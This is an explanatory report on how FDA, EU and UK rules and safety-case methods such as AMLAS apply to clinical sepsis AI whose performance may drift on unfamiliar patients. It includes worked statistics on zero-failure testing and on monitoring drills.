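The FDA's device rules apply only to software that is legally a medical device. As FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) notes, section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some functions. Decision-support software falls outside the rules if it meets all four of these conditions:

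- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that lists the antibiotics a guideline recommends, with a link to the guideline, probably meets all four criteria. Software that looks for bleeding on a CT scan fails the first. A sepsis score is most likely to fail the fourth, because a nurse cannot retrace how the model calculated it. The FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device.

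MedTech Dive (2026) reports that the FDA changed its guidance without notice at the start of 2026 and exempted some types of decision support. A hospital should therefore ask its supplier in writing whether the product is a device and, if not, which exemption applies. If the product is exempt, the FDA has not reviewed it and the hospital's own tests may be the only independent check.

### What the FDA requires and what it recommends

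Device manufacturers must run a quality system that manages risks, including the risk that a model becomes less accurate. They must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals have a narrower duty. If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown.

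These reporting duties depend mainly on harm. If the flag rate triples and no patient suffers, a US hospital has nothing it must report.

Most of what the FDA has written about changes in patient populations is advice. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (draft, January 2025) covers devices before and after go-live, and uses "should" to mean a recommendation. Before sale, it says, manufacturers should test the model on data independent of its training data, report results by sex, age, race, hospital site and equipment, and test how well the model handles foreseeable changes in its data. For some products, the FDA may also want to know how well clinicians perform with the device. Testing clinicians with the device could show that they miss more treatments when a score is withheld, which testing the model alone cannot show.

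After sale, manufacturers should watch for changes in patients, disease prevalence, input data and users' behaviour. They should also have a plan for correcting problems and tell users what the monitoring finds. According to the draft, testing before sale may not fully control the risks, because the conditions in which a model is used change.

The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for products cleared through the 510(k) route, where the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most AI devices take this route. The agency may require a plan for a new type of device, or as a condition of approval for the highest-risk devices. A hospital can't assume that a cleared product has a monitoring plan, so it should ask to see one before buying.

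FDA had not finalized the draft as of October 2026. Its list for fiscal year 2026 put the final version among its lower priorities. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the list for fiscal year 2027 moved it to the top group, so the agency aims to finish it by the end of September 2027.

The FDA also sought outside views on monitoring in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025). It asked what "triggers the need for additional assessments and more intensive evaluation" and how people define a decline in performance, and it was particularly interested in methods already in large-scale clinical use. The comment period closed in December 2025. The request proposed no policy, but it shows that the FDA had not settled when a change in a model's behaviour should prompt action.

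ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates medical device safety, may provide part of the answer. In November 2026 its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that it had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use and was looking for hospitals to take part. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) notes that he gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. ECRI has also begun to receive reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems, which a hospital could use to report a fault that has not yet harmed anyone.

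Monitoring would matter even more for devices based on generative AI, such as the language model that assesses borderline COMPOSER patients. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, describes an August 2026 discussion paper in which the FDA considers accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs. This is reasonable only if the monitoring takes place, and many hospitals do not monitor most of their models. The FDA would need to specify who must do the monitoring and what happens if they don't.

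### Changes the FDA can authorise in advance

If a model is less accurate on unfamiliar patients, the manufacturer may want to retrain it. A significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA submission, which takes time. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review specified changes as part of the original submission. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

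A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The method covers the choice of data, retraining, performance evaluation and the procedure for updating devices in use. Plans are optional, and the guidance on their contents is not binding. But a manufacturer that wants to avoid later submissions needs the FDA to authorise its plan and must then follow it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes still require a new submission.

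The table applies this to a sepsis model. The judgements are inferred from the purpose of such plans, and the FDA has not ruled on these examples.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on recent patients, with the same inputs and purpose | Yes, if the plan specifies the data, the tests and the pass marks |
| Adjust the model after laboratories adopt a new troponin test | Yes, if the plan describes this type of change |
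| Add the result of a test for a new virus as an input | Probably not, unless the manufacturer foresaw that input |
| Use the model to diagnose the new virus | No, because this is a new purpose |

Plans therefore suit changes that somebody can describe beforehand, such as new equipment or an ageing population, but help less with a new disease. Even where retraining is allowed, the manufacturer must first collect data from enough patients with confirmed diagnoses, and the hospital must keep patients safe in the meantime.

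A plan could still give a flag rate some regulatory force, along the lines COMPOSER's developers suggested. If a manufacturer wrote "a rate above 7% for two weeks" into an authorised plan as the trigger for retraining, it would have to follow that threshold for that product. The plan would also need a rule for accepting or rejecting the retrained version, and AEGIS is one published model for such a rule.

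### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to most diagnostic software. Manufacturers must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious threat to public health.

Article 88 of the regulation, on trend reporting, is the closest EU law comes to a flag-rate threshold. It requires a manufacturer to report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. The manufacturer chooses the threshold, but its monitoring plan must set out the statistical method it will use to identify such an increase.

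The regulation defines incidents broadly, including malfunctions and declines in performance, but it is unclear whether low-confidence flags count. A flag on a patient with a rare disease means the system is working as intended, whereas forty flags in a day caused by a broken laboratory connection look more like a malfunction. A hospital should ask the manufacturer whether its trend plan counts flags and, if so, whether the hospital must send the manufacturer daily totals.

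The AI Act will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems with a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment, and products that already need an outside assessment under EU product law, as most diagnostic software does. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties for both groups, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

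The later date therefore applies to a ward sepsis system that is a medical device. But emergency patient triage is on the list of sensitive uses, so a hospital with an AI triage tool should check whether it must be ready by December 2027. The duties may change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

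As the Act stands, four of its duties bear closely on unfamiliar patients:

- **Human oversight.** The manufacturer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it.
- **Duties of the hospital.** The Act calls an organisation that uses a system a deployer. The hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities.
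- **Monitoring after sale.** The manufacturer must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The hospital must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. The lost data in the British X-ray study show why such a minimum is useful.
- **Serious incidents.** A hospital that identifies one must inform the manufacturer immediately, and then the authorities. For medical devices, the Act's own reports to the authorities cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because deaths and injuries already go through the Medical Device Regulation.

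The duty to suspend use matters most here. It applies when the hospital has reason to think there is a risk, even if nobody has been hurt. But the Act does not specify how large a rise in flags would be reason enough. A hospital that has already written down its own threshold can more easily show that it acted in time, though it will also have less excuse if it failed to do so.

### The United Kingdom

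Health software used in National Health Service (NHS) care in England must meet two safety standards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that put the software into use. According to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), the standards require a hazard log, which lists each way the software could harm patients and the controls against it, and a clinical safety case showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Monitoring and incident management must continue after the software goes live.

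The NHS is therefore the only one of these systems that already makes hospitals write a safety case, but its standards were designed for conventional software. Gigiu points out that they do not define how a safety case should deal with changes in a model's performance over time. He attributes the difficulty partly to AI giving different outputs for identical inputs. Many language models do this, but a sepsis score built from fixed decision trees always gives the same output for the same data. Its performance can still change over time because the patients change.

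The standards also require an estimate of how likely each hazard is. A manufacturer can use past records to estimate how often a laboratory connection fails, but nobody has such records for a new disease, so a low likelihood for it in the hazard log would be a guess.

Gigiu proposes filling the gap by using explanations of the model's outputs at five stages, from design to monitoring. The Southampton study gives some support for tracking explanations over time, but explanations did little to protect clinicians' individual decisions from a biased model. Gigiu, the sole author, illustrates the framework with a simulated sepsis system, so nobody has yet shown that the framework prevents harm.

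The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Since June 2025, binding rules in Great Britain have required manufacturers to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents to the agency. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme that works through regulatory problems using real AI products. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care. US and UK officials were still discussing rules better suited to generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

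### From test results to a safety case

A safety case goes further than a file of test results, because it states what the hospital claims and why the evidence supports it. Researchers at the University of York have published the best-known method for machine learning, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The method, known as AMLAS, has six stages:

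1. Define the system's task, its surroundings and the hazards to which the model could contribute.
2. Turn these into safety requirements for the model, such as a maximum rate of missed cases.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way the developers trained it.
5. Test the model against the requirements on data that the developers did not use in training.
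6. Show that it remains safe once it is part of the wider system, including when it receives inputs it was not designed for.

Each stage produces a piece of the argument and the evidence for it. If a test at the fifth stage fails, the developers return to an earlier stage. For unfamiliar patients, the first and last stages matter most, because developers must state in the first which patients the model is for and examine in the last what happens when a different patient arrives.

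Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) give a clinical example in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They examined the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. With clinicians' help, they defined four types of hazardous decision and counted them in stored intensive-care records. The system recommended fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors had made for three of the four types, and the difference for the fourth was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the system with penalties for such decisions, which made it safer without reducing its measured performance.

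This shows the value of naming hazards before testing, because an average performance measure could have hidden them. But clinicians could already describe all four hazards, and the patients were already known to have sepsis. No doctor acted on the recommendations, so the study could not show how staff would respond to them.

### A short case for three hazards

The invented hospital's overall claim could be that its sepsis system is acceptably safe on its 14 wards when used alongside usual care, as long as certain controls are working. The table sets out the argument for three hazards. The claims, controls and limits are suggestions based on the evidence in earlier sections.

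| Hazard | Claim | Controls | Evidence before go-live | What would overturn the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new disease gets a confident low-risk score | Staff test low-scoring patients as promptly as before the system | Routine observations whatever the score; random review of unflagged charts | Test times recorded in shadow mode; tests with held-out diseases | Later tests for low-scoring patients |
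| Staff read a withheld score as a negative result | Staff miss treatments no more often than they would without the system | A "not assessed" message that gives the reason | A comparison of wordings on written cases | More missed treatments among flagged patients |
| Flags rise and nobody acts | Someone with authority to restrict the system decides what to do within four hours of a signal | Control charts; a clinical lead and a deputy; one phone number | Unannounced drills, some at night | A signal that nobody answers in time |

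No evidence could show that the detector will recognise a new disease, since a new disease can produce the same readings as a familiar one. For new diseases, the table therefore makes a claim about staff, which the hospital can check. Suppose that in shadow mode 30% of feverish patients with low scores had a lactate test within three hours, and after go-live only 20% did. With 200 such patients in each period, the fall is 2.3 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital would learn that low scores may be delaying tests, and it would learn this before it knew of any patient harmed by a delay.

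Random review adds some protection. If ten patients with the new disease are in the hospital and the system flags none of them, a doctor who reads five randomly chosen unflagged charts a day has about a 60% chance of opening at least one of these patients' charts within a week. She may not recognise what she sees, so the protection is weak.

Most of the evidence on withheld scores has to be collected before go-live. With 2.4 sepsis patients a day and a 5% flag rate, only about 44 patients a year will have both sepsis and a withheld score. After a year, a missed-treatment rate of 31% would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a rise like the one in the deferral experiment, from 31% to 42%, could easily go unnoticed. A comparison on written cases can collect several hundred decisions in weeks, although those decisions are less realistic.

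The hospital has already calculated how soon the chart should signal a rise in flags, but it needs a drill to test whether anyone will respond. The data scientist adds simulated flags to a copy of the chart, leaving patient records untouched, and lets the normal alarm go out. The drill measures the time until someone with authority makes a decision. Schabacker's question to hospitals, "Who has the authority?", has at least three answers here, and the drill should test them all, because different people may have the authority to override a single output, suspend the system on a ward and approve its return.

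### What 60 successful tests can prove

Suppose the hospital tests its system on 60 patients with diseases held out of the training data. A missed case is one that gets a low score and no flag, and the system misses none. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^60

If the miss rate were 5%, the probability of finding no misses in 60 patients would be 4.6%. A test with no misses is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate slightly below 5%. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the rule of three, which puts it at about 3/n after n tests without a failure. For 60 patients, that is 3/60, or 5%.

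| Unfamiliar patients tested | Upper limit with no misses | Upper limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

If a new disease brought 200 patients to the hospital before anyone recognised it, a 5% miss rate would mean ten missed patients. To bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to 1%, the hospital would need 300 test patients without a single miss.

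The rule assumes that the test patients are independent draws from the group the hospital cares about, which they seldom are. If the 60 patients include 20 with each of three diseases, the hospital has good evidence about those diseases and very little about a fourth. If each disease counts as one test, three successes out of three are compatible with a system that fails on up to 63% of diseases. The hospital could change that figure only by testing patients with other diseases.

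Even a large set of known diseases is only a proxy for an unknown one, and no formula corrects for that. A safety case should therefore report "no misses among 60 patients with these three diseases" rather than claim that the system handles unfamiliar patients safely.

Waiting for real cases would also take too long. If one admission in 100 is an unfamiliar patient and 3% of those patients have sepsis, the hospital would see an unfamiliar patient with sepsis about once every six weeks and would need almost seven years to collect 60 cases.

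The same rule applies to drills. Ten successful drills in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. With one drill a month, the hospital would need five years without a failure to bring that limit down to 5%. Drills are therefore more useful for finding faults, such as an out-of-date phone number, than for proving reliability.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The most serious objection to safety cases comes from an aircraft accident. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as a form to complete and left many hazards open or unclassified, although a careful analysis might have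 found the fault.

Hospitals could easily repeat this mistake. A committee that has used a sepsis model for years without a known disaster may write its safety case assuming that the model is safe. But routine use doesn't prove that a model works, as the first Epic model showed.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a reason to expect such failures in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. One column of the table applies this advice by making the hospital list in advance what would overturn each claim.

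Defenders of safety cases reply that the case should change as the system runs. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes using monitoring data to continually update confidence in the argument. For a hospital, this means that monitoring results must be able to invalidate a claim and, with it, permission to use the system. If the hospital claims in its safety case that someone responds to every signal within four hours, and one goes unanswered for a weekend, the claim is false. The hospital should then restrict the system until it has fixed the problem, even if no patient was harmed.

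Suppose, for example, that a hospital using the Epic model in the spring of 2020 had claimed in its safety case that the share of patients with an alert would stay within control limits, and had committed to suspending the alerts if it did not. By the earlier estimate, the control chart would have shown the claim to be false about a week before Michigan paused its alerts.

The reply has limits, because monitoring can overturn a claim only when enough data arrive. The invented hospital would need more than a year to show convincingly that staff were missing treatments after the system withheld a score. Monitoring also cannot overturn a claim about a new disease that resembles an old one unless somebody notices the disease by other means. For these claims, those writing the safety case should state openly that live evidence will be slow or absent, and rely more on controls that work without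 it, such as routine observations for every patient.

Staff can also undermine the safety case by rewriting it to fit the results. A team that has spent two years installing a system has a reason to decide that a 9% flag rate is acceptable, even if it exceeds the original limit. The hospital should therefore record the limits before go-live and give someone outside the team the power to enforce them. In England this could be the clinical safety officer, the clinician responsible under NHS standards for approving the safety case.
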